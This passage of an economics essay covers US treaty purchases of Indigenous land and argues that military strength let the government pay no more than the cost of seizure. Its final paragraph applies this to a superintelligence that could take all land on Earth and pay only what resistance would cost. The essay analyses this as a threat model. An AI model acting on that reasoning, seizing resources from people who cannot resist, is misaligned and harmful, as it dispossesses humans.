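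The United States bought a great deal of land from Indigenous nations. The Indian Claims Commission's *Final Report* counts 370 treaties in which they gave up nearly two billion acres. According to an Independent Institute essay that draws on Anderson and McChesney's work, payments had reached about $800 million by the twentieth century. If both figures cover roughly the same land, the average price was about 40 cents an acre. Even the Louisiana Purchase of 1803 mostly gave the United States the right to negotiate with Indigenous nations for their land. Slate's *The True Cost of the Louisiana Purchase* (2017) reports that after paying France $15 million, the United States needed 222 cessions from those nations, covering 576 million acres, the last of them in 1970.

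A purchase could still be a bad bargain for the seller. *The elasticity of force* (Wood 1992) concluded that the government used its military strength to lower the prices it paid in treaties. This would work because, by the earlier inequality, a buyer who could take the land instead will pay no more than the expense and penalty of taking it, *c* + *p*, even if the land is worth much more. If a tract is worth $50,000 to the government and a war for it would cost $20,000, the government might pay up to $20,000 to avoid the war. If better weapons and railways cut the cost of war to $500, it would pay at most $500 for the same land.

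The standing army's role is less certain than Anderson and McChesney's account suggests. Del Angel, Hess and Weidenmier (2022), in *European Recessions and Native American Conflict*, studied deadly conflicts between the US Army and Indigenous nations in the West from 1869 to 1890. They used British recessions to isolate immigration unrelated to frontier conditions. Immigration combined with railway access raised the probability of conflict by about 46 percent, while the army's size had no significant effect. Since the army was already permanent by 1869, their results can't show whether settlers with only local militias would have bargained more.

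Del Angel and colleagues also found no significant effect on conflict from gold and silver discoveries, and only a negligible one from higher commodity prices. This is evidence against the idea that more valuable land always meant more fighting. Gold did lead to war in the Black Hills, but in general the number of people arriving seems to have mattered more. The study measures conflict, not land loss, and Congress took much of the land in this period without a battle.

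Clear land titles would probably make it easy for a superintelligence to bargain with people, since it could find every owner and draft every contract with almost no effort. But titles wouldn't make the land harder to seize. If people could do at most $1 million of damage before losing a fight over the land, and nobody else would punish the AI for taking it, the AI would have no selfish reason to pay more than about $1 million for all the land on Earth.
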